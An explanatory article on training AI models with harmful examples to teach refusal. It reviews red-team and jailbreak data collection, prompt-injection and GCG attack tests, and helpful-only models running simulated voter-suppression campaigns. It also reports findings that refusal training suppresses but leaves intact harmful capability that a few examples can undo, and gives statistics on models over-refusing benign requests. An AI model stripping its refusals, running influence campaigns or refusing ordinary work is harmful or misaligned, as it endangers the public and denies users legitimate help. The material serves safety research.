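# Training AI systems on disallowed outputs: whether examples of harm can teach refusal without teaching harm

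## What disallowed outputs are and how they enter training

A disallowed output is text, code or an image that a developer's policy forbids an AI model to produce. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, gives hateful content and illicit advice as examples; working malware is another common one. The companies that build large language models, which write text by predicting one word after another, have a lot of this material. They pay people to provoke models into producing it, generate it with other models, and catch it with filters on web pages and customers' conversations. Some of it goes into refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. But a language model learns largely by imitation, so it could learn to copy the harmful answers it is trained on. Researchers disagree about whether training on such material can make a model safer without also making it better at causing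 harm.

A model's refusal boundary is the division between the requests it answers and the requests it declines. The boundary can shift with the user. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the kind of safety document developers publish with new models, describes training that makes the boundary more conservative for users whom OpenAI has flagged as potentially high risk. A model can also answer part of a request and decline the rest. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), also from OpenAI, describes an approach that judges the answer rather than the request, so that a request with both good and bad uses, such as one for a historical description of a bomb recipe, gets whatever help fits within the safety rules. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two sets of safeguards, gives an example in which a tester wanted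 a scene for a novel involving a deceptive phone call about polling locations. The model helped with the scene but withheld the script of the call, which would have worked just as well in real life.

Harmful capability is what a model could do to help someone cause harm if it were willing. Willingness is how readily a model produces a disallowed output that it is able to produce; some papers call this "propensity". A model can be high in one and low in the other, and one of Anthropic's tests shows both cases. The test gives a model tools for creating accounts and posting on simulated social media platforms, and tells it to run a campaign lasting several weeks, for instance to depress turnout for a candidate. The simulation bans accounts and limits posting rates during the campaign. Each attempt can earn up to 32 points on a rubric, and Anthropic reports the median of eight attempts at the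 hardest level.

Claude Mythos 5.1 can do the task but refuses to. To measure its ability, Anthropic ran the test on a helpful-only model, a version trained to comply with requests and not trained to refuse. The version in this test had "reduced" harmlessness training, so a little reluctance may have remained. It scored 29.5 on the voter suppression campaign and 28.5 on a second campaign, meant to inflame social divisions. The fully trained version refused both. The targets were simulated users, so Anthropic left open whether such a campaign would work on people.

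The helpful-only version of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, was willing to attempt the same campaigns but unable to carry them out, scoring 23.5 and 26.0. Anthropic judged in that model's *System Card* (2026) that many steps of a real operation would still need substantial human direction. This inability is a matter of degree, since the two models' scores on the second campaign differ by only 2.5 points.

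### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. The model's weights, or parameters, start as random numbers, and a training program adjusts them until the model is good at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in web pages, books, code and other text. Anthropic describes its pretraining data as a mix of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and text that other models generated, with cleaning steps that include removing duplicates and classifying content. Most of a model's information about locks or viruses comes from this stage.

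Fine-tuning continues the same process on a much smaller set of examples, each a request with an answer, and turns a text predictor into an assistant. For refusal training, the developer pairs harmful requests with refusals or other safe answers. In *Two to Tango*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note that later fine-tuning on ordinary tasks may erode safety behaviour, and they select safe answers to mix back into the training data.

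Preference training uses preference pairs, which are two answers to the same request, one marked preferred and the other rejected. One part of each update pushes the probability of the preferred answer up, and an opposing part pushes the probability of the rejected one down. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) describes this for models that handle images as well as text. Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

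Pretraining and ordinary fine-tuning share one measure of error, the next-token loss. In the form that Chen and colleagues use for fine-tuning, for a request $x$ and an answer $y$ made up of $|y|$ tokens, it is

$$\ell(x,y) = -\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Here $p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability the model assigns to the actual next word, given the request and all the earlier words of the answer. The loss is minus the log of that probability, averaged over the answer. A word with probability 0.5 has a loss of about 0.7, and one with probability 0.01 has a loss of about 4.6. Training changes the weights to lower the loss, which it can do only by making the words in the example more probable.

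Suppose that after some request a model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.2, "Sorry" 0.7 and a third word 0.1, and that the training example continues with "Sure". The model computes these probabilities from a score for each word. To lower the loss fastest, training raises the score of the actual word in proportion to one minus its probability, and lowers the score of every other word in proportion to that word's probability. If the scores change by exactly these amounts, +0.8 for "Sure", −0.7 for "Sorry" and −0.1 for the third word, the probability of "Sure" rises from 0.2 to about 0.50 and that of "Sorry" falls from 0.7 to about 0.39. Real training steps are far smaller, and they change weights that the model uses for all its predictions, so predictions after similar requests shift too.

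Nothing in that calculation depends on what the words mean. A recipe for soup and a recipe for poison get the same treatment.

The effect of training on a text depends on how well the model already predicts it. If the model gives the next word a probability of 0.95, the upward push on that word is 0.05, compared with nearly 1 if the probability is 0.001. So a harmful answer whose facts the model already has will mostly teach it to begin answering such requests, while an answer with unfamiliar facts will also teach it some of those facts. Teaching new facts is most worrying for dangerous knowledge, meaning precise technical facts that would help someone cause serious harm, such as details of pathogens.

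### Where the material comes from

A red team attacks a system to find its weaknesses. Red-team data are records of attempts to make a model produce disallowed outputs, including the attempts that worked. People write some of these attacks, such as the crowd workers Anthropic engages through outside platforms, but other models generate many more. OpenAI uses the output of automated attackers, including one it calls GPT-Red, for both training and testing. In one set of tests, it drew half the prompts from an attacker that had supplied no training data, to check whether the robustness gained in training carries over to new attacks.

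Helpful-only models are a second source, since they will write a disallowed answer when asked. Anthropic's influence test alone produces 48 simulated campaigns for each model tested, with eight attempts at each of three difficulty levels in two scenarios. The company runs these campaigns to measure ability, but the transcripts are also examples of what the released model must not do.

Web pages are another source. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) selected text rated 4 or 5 on a safety scale, meaning significantly harmful, from FineWeb, a large public collection of web pages. It turned each selected page into a dialogue instead of discarding it. In the dialogue, an assistant acknowledges the user's request without judging the person, then briefly explains why the request is inappropriate or harmful.

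Other examples come from real conversations. For *WILDTEAMING at Scale*, Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024) took chats that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged in two public collections of chatbot conversations. They kept about 16,850 prompts that drew harmful answers from a lightly safety-trained model with 7 billion parameters. From these they extracted about 105,000 uses of jailbreak tactics, which are ways of wording a request to get around refusal, and grouped them into about 5,700 kinds. They used the tactics to build a synthetic training set of 262,000 requests with answers, containing both harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them. A set like this is refusal-boundary data, meaning training examples that show a model where to draw the line between answering and refusing. These examples can be refused requests, disallowed outputs or harmless look-alikes.

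Companies can train on their own users' chats. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* allowed the company to train models for its Trust and Safety team on conversations flagged for review. According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks company policies, a later version allows training on flagged conversations even when the user has opted out. Anthropic says the training data for Claude Sonnet 5.5 may also include feedback, bug reports and data that users have explicitly permitted it to use. The same conversation can enter training in quite different ways, so permission to train on it does little to determine its effect.

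### What one harmful answer can do

In a mild record, someone asks how to pick a neighbour's lock while the neighbour is away. One answer complies, beginning "Start with a tension wrench", and another refuses, beginning "I can't help with getting into someone else's home".

The developer could train the model to imitate the compliant answer. Fine-tuning on it makes every word of the answer more likely, including the opening that commits the model to helping and the later words about wrenches and pins. Pretraining would also make the words of the request more likely. No developer wants this for a model it means to release, but harmful text can get into training data by accident, and researchers sometimes put it there on purpose. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on ordinary instructions mixed with potentially unsafe red-team pairs, to see how well different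 methods preserved safety.

In plain refusal training, the target is the refusal, so training makes the model more likely to begin with "I can't help" and less likely to begin any other way, including with "Start with". The later words of the compliant answer aren't part of the calculation, so training doesn't directly change the probability of "wrench" after "Start with a tension", although shared weights may change it a little.

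In a preference pair, the refusal is preferred and the compliant answer is rejected, so the whole text of the compliant answer enters training. Training makes the words of the refusal more likely and those of the compliant answer less likely. Lowering a probability has less predictable effects than raising one, because the lost probability must move to other outputs and the rejected answer doesn't indicate which ones. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) finds that it gathers on whatever was already most likely.

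The compliant answer can also serve as context. Loss masking keeps chosen words visible to the model during training but excludes them from the loss, so the model isn't directly trained to predict them. Fine-tuning commonly masks the request this way, which is why the sum in the formula above runs over $y$ and skips $x$. A developer can also mask the harmful answer by placing the request first, then the compliant answer, then the refusal, and counting the loss only on the refusal. Training then makes the refusal more likely when it follows the harmful answer. It doesn't directly train the model to write the words about wrenches or to avoid writing them. But it does change the weights that process those words, so it takes an experiment to find out whether the model has learned anything about writing them.

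A fourth use is to train a classifier, a separate model that only labels text, on the compliant answer. The classifier receives the request and the answer and learns to label them "harmful". This leaves the language model's own weights unchanged. The earlier Anthropic policy's reference to models for the Trust and Safety team seems to describe this kind of use.

Finally, the developer can leave the record out. This is called filtering, and it removes selected material before the model sees it, so training doesn't push the model towards or away from anything in the record. A classifier often makes the selection. In *THINKSAFE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) had models write their own training answers after an added instruction told them that the prompt was harmful and that they should refuse. Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter classifier, then checked each answer. The loss on an answer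 is minus the log of its probability, multiplied by one if the classifier accepts it and by zero if not. A compliant answer about the lock would therefore add nothing to the loss unless the classifier missed it, in which case the model would be trained to imitate it.

### Measuring refusal

Researchers mostly evaluate refusal training by attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests to which a model gives a harmful answer. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues that what this rate estimates depends on how the tester defines the attack and combines the attempts, and on a judge that is often highly imperfect. The paper gives the example of defining undesirable behaviour as any response that contains the word "hibiscus", which would be precise but useless.

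An attack's success rate can differ greatly depending on whether it is measured per attempt or per scenario. In one of Anthropic's tests of Claude Fable 5.1, an automated attacker hid instructions in material that the model handled while coding, and had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. It succeeded in 9% of attempts, but at least once in 31 of the 40 scenarios (78%). The second figure is more relevant when an attacker can keep trying.

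Which outputs count as disallowed also depends on the graders' standards. In another Anthropic test, the model declined to give a drug dose for injection but then explained in detail how to inject more safely. The graders were deliberately strict and counted many such answers as failures, including ones that discouraged use. An answer can also break the rules and still be useless to a criminal, so a high attack success rate is weak evidence of harmful capability. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) distinguishes getting past a safeguard from getting an informative, reliable answer.

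A low attack success rate is even weaker evidence that the capability is absent. A refusal gets the same score whether the model couldn't do the task or could have done it well. On the influence campaigns, the fully trained Mythos 5.1 would have had an attack success rate of zero, while the helpful-only version scored close to full marks. A low rate may also mean that the attackers were unimaginative or gave up early. To measure capability, testers first have to remove the model's unwillingness, which is the purpose of helpful-only models.

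A model can also achieve a low attack success rate by refusing nearly everything, so the second measure is over-refusal, which means declining harmless requests. The standard example, which *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses, is "How to kill a python process", an everyday programming question that contains the word "kill". As with attacks, another model often judges the responses. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) uses GPT-5.1 to decide whether a refusal was unwarranted.

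The rate of harmful answers can be badly misleading on its own. Lee and colleagues applied plain refusal training to Qwen3-0.6B, a reasoning model with 0.6 billion parameters. Its rate of harmful answers on the HarmBench test fell from 68% to 44%, but its refusals of harmless prompts rose from 5% to 84%. In the 4-billion-parameter version, harmful answers fell from 38% to 33%, and refusals of harmless prompts rose from about 1% to 32%. Both models are small, and refusals of harmless prompts rose less in the larger one. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) compares two defences that had similar attack success rates on HarmBench. On 1,000 harmless prompts that sound toxic, the model refused 53% before either defence, 66% with one and 99% with the other.

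Adding harmless look-alikes to the training data greatly reduces unnecessary refusals. In an older experiment, Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on their dataset. The model trained on the harmful requests alone gave harmful answers to 0.2% of jailbreak attempts, but it refused 54.4% of harmless requests worded like jailbreaks. The model trained on the harmless part of the dataset as well gave harmful answers to 1.7% of jailbreak attempts and refused 1.6% of the harmless look-alikes. The two models refused plainly worded harmless requests at similar rates (10.0% and 8.8%), so a test with only those requests would have missed most of the unnecessary refusals.

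Over-refusal rates depend heavily on the test set. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.1 refused none of the benign test requests when it ran without a system prompt, the standing instructions that a product adds to every conversation. With the system prompt for Anthropic's own chat site, it refused 0.34%, and its share of harmless responses to harmful requests rose from 94.7% to 99.5%. Those requests covered sensitive subjects in general, while the 1,000 prompts in the comparison of two defences were ones that widely used models tend to refuse, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

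### Four views

People who train models or study the training disagree about what to do with a record like the one about the lock, and disagree more sharply about worse ones. Some hold that refusal training changes only a model's willingness to produce harmful output and leaves its ability to do so about the same. Others argue that a model must see harmful material in training to recognise and refuse it. A stricter position is that dangerous material should stay out of training altogether, because no attacker can extract what a model never learned. Others would allow the material in training as long as the model never learns to write it.

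## The view that refusal training changes willingness and not capability

A model that declines to write malware may still know how to write it. People who hold that refusal training changes only willingness treat this as the normal case. Step by step, their argument is:

1. A model gets its harmful capability from pretraining.
2. A harmful request paired with a refusal contains no harmful answer, so the model has nothing harmful to imitate.
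3. Training on such pairs therefore changes whether the model answers, and leaves what it could say about the same.

These steps mostly hold up. Their main weakness is that the experiments behind them mostly measure refusals and general ability, and rarely measure harmful capability.

### What a few hundred refusals do

The clearest early evidence comes from Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*. They took 2,000 questions from Anthropic's public red-team data and had GPT-3.5 Turbo turn each into an instruction and write a safe response, usually a refusal. They added between 100 and 2,000 of these pairs to 20,000 ordinary instructions and fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B on the mixtures.

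Without the safety pairs, LLaMA 7B gave unsafe responses to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions that the authors checked by hand. Harmfulness scores began to fall with only 100 pairs, and 500 to 1,000 pairs lowered them substantially. According to the paper, safety examples need to make up only 3% of the data.

Adding all 2,000 pairs hardly changed LLaMA 7B's general ability. It scored 77.1 with the pairs and 77.2 without them on BoolQ (yes-or-no reading questions), 34.6 versus 34.8 on OpenBookQA (elementary science), and 79.3 versus 79.7 on PIQA (physical common sense).

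The model also seems to have had some of the relevant judgement before it saw any safety data. It responded safely when asked about hateful claims in questions that began "Do you think that", but it would argue for the same claims when told to. A few hundred refusals could plausibly have taught it to refuse those instructions too, without teaching it anything about crime or chemistry.

The model learned something fairly narrow, though. When it was trained on the original questions ("How do I break into a house?") instead of the instructions ("Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house"), it complied more often with harmful instructions. A general decision not to help burglars would have covered both wordings. The largest amount of safety data also made the model refuse many harmless requests that sound harmful. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* attributes such refusals to models processing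 these requests similarly to harmful ones.

BoolQ and the other benchmarks test ordinary skills, and the study didn't make the tuned model willing to give burglary advice again and then compare that advice with the original model's. The study is therefore good evidence about willingness and general ability, but only indirect evidence about harmful capability.

### What pretraining supplies

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, looked for where models store facts before and after the later stages of training. They ran a model on a true statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and on a false one that put Seattle in France. Then they copied the model's internal activations from the true run into the false run, one layer and one word at a time. If a copied activation pushed the model's verdict from "false" towards "true", they counted that position as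 holding the relevant knowledge.

For Llama-3.1-8B, the map of these positions in the base model (the model after pretraining alone) correlated at 0.98 or higher with the map in the finished chat model on all seven datasets. Copying activations from the base model into the chat model almost always worked, but copying in the other direction often failed. This suggests that later training adds new ways of representing facts and leaves the old ones usable. The tests used simple facts about cities, numbers and translations, so the result is little direct evidence about pathogens, but it fits the claim that pretraining supplies the knowledge.

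Models also learn some refusal in pretraining. In *Base LLMs refuse too* (2024), Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues gave 100 harmful requests to the base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B, and counted a response as a refusal if it opened with a phrase like "I'm sorry". The base models refused 48% of the requests on average, and their chat versions refused 90%. Both refused about 3% of harmless requests, so the base models already distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones to some extent.

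One explanation is that recent pretraining data contains text from chatbots. Commenters on the post added that Gemma 2's developers had filtered unsafe text out of its data, and that Qwen2's data included text written by earlier Qwen models. This can't be the whole explanation, because LLaMA 1 refused about half of the requests even though its web data predates ChatGPT. Pythia 12B, an older model, refused 13%, but it refused all of them when the prompt described a helpful and polite assistant, often by claiming not to understand. Because refusal rates change this much with the prompt, they don't measure anything very stable. One commenter suggested that a base model continues the text in character, and would predict fewer scruples from a "henchman" than from an "assistant".

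It's less clear whether refusal training strengthens this existing behaviour or builds something new. Researchers study this with a "refusal direction", the average difference between a model's activations on harmful requests and on harmless ones. Kissane and colleagues found that in Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5, the chat model's direction also controlled refusals in the base model, and concluded that fine-tuning had reinforced an existing mechanism. LLaMA 1 fit this pattern less well.

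Du and colleagues got a different result when they tested the base model's refusal direction in the chat model. Base Llama-3.1-8B refused 21% of harmful prompts, and the chat version refused 98%. Removing the chat model's own refusal direction cut its refusals to 1%, but removing the base model's direction cut them only to 95%.

Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) report a result in *SafeEvo* that may explain some of the disagreement. They searched base models of 7 and 8 billion parameters for small sets of neurons that could produce refusals on their own, and found sets containing less than 1% of the neurons. When they repeated the search on the same model, the new sets overlapped with the old ones by only 26%. If a model has several ways to refuse, a new refusal direction after training doesn't prove that the old mechanism is gone, or that training built the new one from nothing.

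### Whether refusal data is free of harmful content

A developer can leave out the harmful requests as well as the harmful answers. An, Kim and Kim (2024) tried this in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* with a method they call response tuning. It drops the request $x$ from the fine-tuning loss and trains on $p(y_t \mid y_{<t})$, so the model is fine-tuned on answers alone.

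The resulting models could still follow instructions. Human raters found 97% of responses acceptable from a Llama-3.1-8B trained this way, compared with 99% after ordinary fine-tuning and about 5% before any. The authors then mixed 500 refusals into 1,000 ordinary answers, and measured how often the models refused harmful requests they had never seen in fine-tuning:

| Model | Ordinary answers only, no requests | With 500 refusals, no requests | With 500 refusals and their requests |
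|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 42% | 88% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39% | 62% | 91% |
| Mistral-7B | 21% | 49% | 89% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 21% | 45% | 90% |

The refusals included descriptions of what was being refused, such as "instructions on how to commit a crime", and this was enough for the models to refuse new requests at least some of the time. The gap between the last two columns is large for three of the four models, but it depends on the ordinary answers in the mix. With ordinary answers from another dataset, Llama-3.1-8B refused more often when trained without the harmful requests (85%) than with them (77%). So a developer can teach a fair amount of refusal without showing the model any harmful requests, but not reliably.

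Most developers do include the requests, which can contain harmful information. Someone who asks a model to fix broken malware has to paste in the malware, and unless the developer masks the request, training pushes the model to reproduce that code. Refusals can also contain harmful information. An explanation of why two cleaning products must never be mixed is sound safety advice, but it also answers some questions a model should refuse.

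This is a small problem for a dataset like the one in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, where most requests are a single line. It could be a bigger problem for long red-team transcripts, which may contain pages of technical detail before the final refusal.

### What changes inside the model

If training changes only willingness, the mechanisms that produce harmful text should still be there afterwards. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) tested this in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* on GPT-2 medium, a model with 355 million parameters that was already old at the time. They used preference training, with toxic text as the rejected half of each pair. This is a harder test for the view than refusal-only data would be, because the training pushed directly against the toxic text.

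The researchers first trained a simple classifier on the model's activations to recognise toxic comments, and used it to find vectors in the weights that promote insults and swearing. Subtracting one of these vectors while the model was writing lowered its average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305. They then built 24,576 pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations and applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of preference training, which lowered the original model's score to 0.208.

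The model's weights, including the toxic vectors, had barely changed, but the toxic vectors were much less active. Many tiny changes in earlier layers had added up to a shift in the activations, which now mostly fell outside the region that triggers those vectors. Lee and colleagues concluded that the training had bypassed the capability without removing it. As a check, they made a small edit to the trained model's weights, with no new training text, and the toxicity score went back up to 0.458.

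Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, repeated the analysis on GPT-2 medium and three newer models, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B. They found that reduced activation of toxic neurons explains only 2.5 to 24% of the drop in toxicity, so the original account of the mechanism was too simple. The rest comes from small shifts across all the neurons of the same type, about half of which reduce toxicity while the rest increase it. The weights barely changed in these models either, which is the most relevant finding for whether training removes a capability.

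However, small weight changes are weaker evidence than they look. In Llama-3.1-8B they were enough to halve the toxicity score, so they could in principle have altered other things. The behaviour came back in GPT-2 without any toxic text to relearn it from, which is better evidence.

The experiment by Yu and colleagues gives similar evidence for harmful requests. When they switched off the refusal neurons in their three base models, the attack success rate on HarmBench rose from 33–48% to 88–91%. Switching off the same number of random neurons had a much smaller effect. The other weights stayed fixed, so the models can't have learned any new facts. However, an automatic judge scored the answers on whether they were harmful in kind, not whether they would work.

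Some evidence also suggests that models treat refusing as a decision in its own right. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) finds that refusals for lack of knowledge and refusals on safety grounds share a dominant direction. It describes refusal as a shared commitment that the model then fills in according to the reason for refusing.

The models in these studies of internals have at most 9 billion parameters. Anthropic's influence-campaign test on a frontier model fits the view, but it compared a helpful-only version of Claude Mythos 5.1 with the released version, so it doesn't show how much ability the released version would keep if someone removed its refusals.

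### Whether refusals damage general ability

Bekbayev, Chun and colleagues (2023), in *The Poison of Alignment*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* about general ability. They fine-tuned LLaMA 2 7B on chats from their own app and a public dataset, once with the refusals and once without them.

| Test | Before tuning | Tuned with refusals | Tuned without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
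| MMLU (exam questions) | 45.94 | 45.63 | 49.31 |
| BBH (varied hard tasks) | 32.04 | 34.28 | 35.69 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 14.02 | 9.15 | 12.20 |
| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 31.57 | 22.61 | 28.10 |

The paper reports damage of 4 to 33%, dividing each difference by the lower score. Measured as a loss from the higher score, the range is 4 to 25%. The largest figure is also the least reliable because it comes from HumanEval, which has only 164 problems, and reflects the difference between solving 15 of them and solving 20.

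A bigger flaw in the design is that taking out the refusals removed about a third of the data, and the study had no comparison model trained with a random third removed. Some of the refusals were also to requests that weren't inappropriate. And even the model tuned without refusals did worse than the untuned one on coding and DROP, so something else in the data or the training also hurt performance.

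The two studies don't really contradict each other. Bianchi and colleagues never used a mixture with more than about 9% safety pairs. Their three benchmarks also only require the model to pick an answer, while the biggest losses in the other study came on tasks where the model has to write code or work out an answer.

Yu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned three models on refusals. Scores on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, fell by 2.6 to 4.6 points, and MMLU scores by 0.5 to 2.3 points. Scores on HellaSwag, where the model picks the best ending for a passage, went up slightly. So a model's reasoning could get modestly worse even if its multiple-choice scores stay flat.

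They attribute the loss to refusal training also changing weights that the model uses for other things. When they restricted the updates to the refusal neurons, no score fell by more than 1.44 points. But restricting updates to an equally small random set of neurons also kept the losses below 2.5 points, so much of the benefit seems to come from changing fewer weights.

The loss of capability matters more for reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, found that safety training restored refusals in such models but degraded their reasoning. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) links the size of the loss to how much the safety examples differ from the model's own way of writing. The paper reports that reducing this difference improved average reasoning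 accuracy by 30.2% over plain fine-tuning on DirectRefusal, a dataset Huang and colleagues had released. On this account, the damage comes mostly from imitating another writer's text rather than from learning to refuse.

The claim that refusal training leaves capability unchanged therefore needs qualifying. Heavy or badly matched refusal data can make a model somewhat worse at reasoning, and presumably at harmful tasks that need it. No developer would want to rely on this effect for safety, since it also makes the model worse at harmless tasks that need reasoning.

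### What the view implies

If the view is right, refusal-only data carries little risk. It gives the model no harmful answers to copy, and a modest amount of it reduces general ability only slightly. Most of the remaining risk comes from long, detailed requests, which a developer can mask, shorten or drop.

Training may be unsafe even when it teaches a model no new facts. If the model already has a dangerous capability, training it on compliant answers could still do serious damage by making it more willing to give them.

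The view also implies that refusal training is easy to undo. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* reports that 10 examples were enough to produce effective refusals, and suggests that safety training mainly activates knowledge the model already has. Refusals that take so little data to produce are probably not hard to remove. Lee and colleagues cite work in which as few as 100 fine-tuning examples undid a model's alignment.

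How much this matters depends on who can change the weights. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can control any further training and retest the refusals afterwards. Once the weights are public, anyone can retrain them, and refusal training offers little protection against someone who does. This is a large part of the argument for keeping dangerous material out of pretraining, which may make a model harder to retrain for harm.

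## The view that models must see harmful material to refuse it well

Leaving harmful text out of pretraining may also make a model worse at refusing. People who argue this reason that a model can refuse only what it recognises. It has to recognise that a question about a neighbour's lock is really about burglary, or that the sentence it is halfway through writing is an insult. It learns to do this mainly in pretraining, and refusal training then teaches it to act on distinctions it can already make. If it can't make them, its refusals will depend on something shallower, such as the word "kill", and it will fail to refuse harmful requests that don't contain that word.

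Parts of this argument have decent support. Base models refuse some harmful requests before any refusal training, and a few hundred examples make them refuse many more, which would be surprising if they had to learn what harm is from those examples alone. Older evidence also suggests that filtering pretraining data weakens a model's ability to recognize harmful text. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), the models pretrained on the most heavily filtered text wrote the least toxic text but were the worst at identifying toxicity. For that task, the paper recommends an inverse filter, which removes the least toxic pages. Toxicity filtering also lowered scores on most kinds of question answering.

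In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) start from the finding by Lee, Bai and colleagues that preference training bypasses a model's ability to write toxic text but does not remove it. They argue that if the ability will survive anyway, developers may as well give the model a clear idea of toxicity, so that later training has a definite target to suppress.

Supporters of the view mean different things by "see". Some think the model needs the harmful text itself, while others think it only needs to learn about harmful subjects, perhaps from rewritten text. The evidence that models need to know about harmful subjects is considerably better than the evidence that they need the original text.

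### Adding toxic text to pretraining

The explanation that Li and colleagues offer depends on how a model stores concepts. A concept such as toxicity seems to correspond roughly to a direction in the model's activations. A model has more concepts than dimensions, so some of the directions have to overlap. The paper defines the entanglement of concept $i$ as

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|,$$

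where $v_i$ is a vector of length one that points in the concept's direction. An entanglement of 0 means that the direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 means that it lies along the same line as another one. If toxicity and medical vocabulary overlapped by 0.9, moving the activations one unit away from toxicity would also move them 0.9 units away from medical vocabulary, and the model would probably get worse at medicine.

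With $N$ directions in $M$ dimensions, the largest entanglement is at least $\sqrt{(N-M)/((N-1)M)}$. But the overlap can be uneven, and Li and colleagues tested whether it is greatest for rare concepts. They trained four-layer models with only four dimensions on sequences from three simple random generators. This gave 12 features, so this lower bound was 0.43. When one generator supplied little of the data, its features were highly entangled. As its share grew, their entanglement fell sharply towards the average for the other features, about 0.8. So in a very small model, at least, a pattern that is rare in training is more entangled with others. Li and colleagues hypothesised that filtering has this effect on toxicity.

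To test that, they pretrained versions of Olmo-1B, a model with about 1 billion parameters, on C4, a cleaned collection of web pages. They added text from 4chan, an internet forum known for abusive posts, in amounts from 0 to 25% of the total. At 25%, simple classifiers applied to the model's attention heads (small components that each process the text separately) were only about one percentage point better on average at identifying toxic passages. But more heads reached high accuracy, which matters more because the next step used only the most accurate heads.

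That step was steering, which shifts the activations of 30 heads away from the toxic direction each time the model writes a word, without further training. An automatic tool scored the toxicity of the model's writing from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts, Toxigen and Real Toxicity Prompts. The last column gives the next-token loss on ordinary web text, which rises as steering damages the model's general ability.

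| Pretraining data | Steering | Toxigen | Real Toxicity Prompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean only | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Clean only | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| Clean only | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% toxic | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% toxic | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% toxic | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% toxic | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

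Without steering, the model trained partly on 4chan data produced more toxic text than the model trained only on clean data, but with weak steering it produced much less. This benefit peaked when about 10% of the training data was toxic and shrank at higher percentages.

The very low scores under strong steering are less impressive because the loss of the model trained with toxic data rose from 2.62 to 3.23, which means that the typical probability it gives to the correct next word fell by nearly half. Strong steering raised the clean model's loss much less. At similar levels of damage, the toxic data still helps a lot on Toxigen, where the model trained with it scores 16.3 at a loss of 2.65 and the clean model scores 19.8 at 2.88. On Real Toxicity Prompts, most of the advantage disappears at higher steering strengths, where the model with toxic data scores 14.3 at a loss of 2.85 and the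 clean model scores 13.3 at 2.88.

Refusal training changes a model's weights and doesn't use steering, so the results after further training are more relevant to it. After preference training on a general-purpose dataset, the model with 10% toxic data scored 27.5 on Toxigen (lower is less toxic) and the clean model scored 38.9. This is the paper's best result for the view, because it needed no steering and the two models had almost the same loss. After ordinary fine-tuning, however, the scores were 37.6 and 39.3. Plain refusal training is a kind of ordinary fine-tuning, so toxic pretraining data may not help it much.

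Only one of the tests used harmful requests. In it, Li and colleagues attacked the models with GCG, which searches for a string of characters that will make a model comply. Without steering, the attack worked on 80% of 200 requests for the clean model and 82% for the one trained with toxic data. With strong steering, the rates fell to 46% and 38.5%. The gap between the two models was then 15 requests, which could easily be chance, and strong steering had also damaged the second model's language more.

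Another possible explanation for all of these results is that the models with toxic data were also trained on more text, and more varied text. This happened because Li and colleagues kept the amount of clean text fixed, to make sure that any bad effects didn't come from losing some of it. They did compare models trained on the same number of tokens, but only by their scores on the MMLU exam questions, which stayed between 31.2% and 32.8%. Some of the benefit quite possibly comes from exposure to informal conversation, which a cleaned web collection may contain little of, so a model trained with an extra 10% of polite forum posts would have been a useful comparison.

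### Rewriting harmful pages

*Safety Pretraining* tests the view on harmful requests, with models of 1.7 billion parameters. It compares five sets of pretraining data. Each model then had the same instruction tuning, which included refusals, followed by harmless fine-tuning on school maths problems, to test whether the refusals would wear off. The final attack success rates were:

| Pretraining data | Attack success rate |
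|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest pages | 43.8% |
| Safest pages and rewritten harmful pages | 33.6% |
| Safest pages, rewritten pages and refusals | 25.1% |
| Safest pages, rewritten pages, refusals and moral education | 20.0% |

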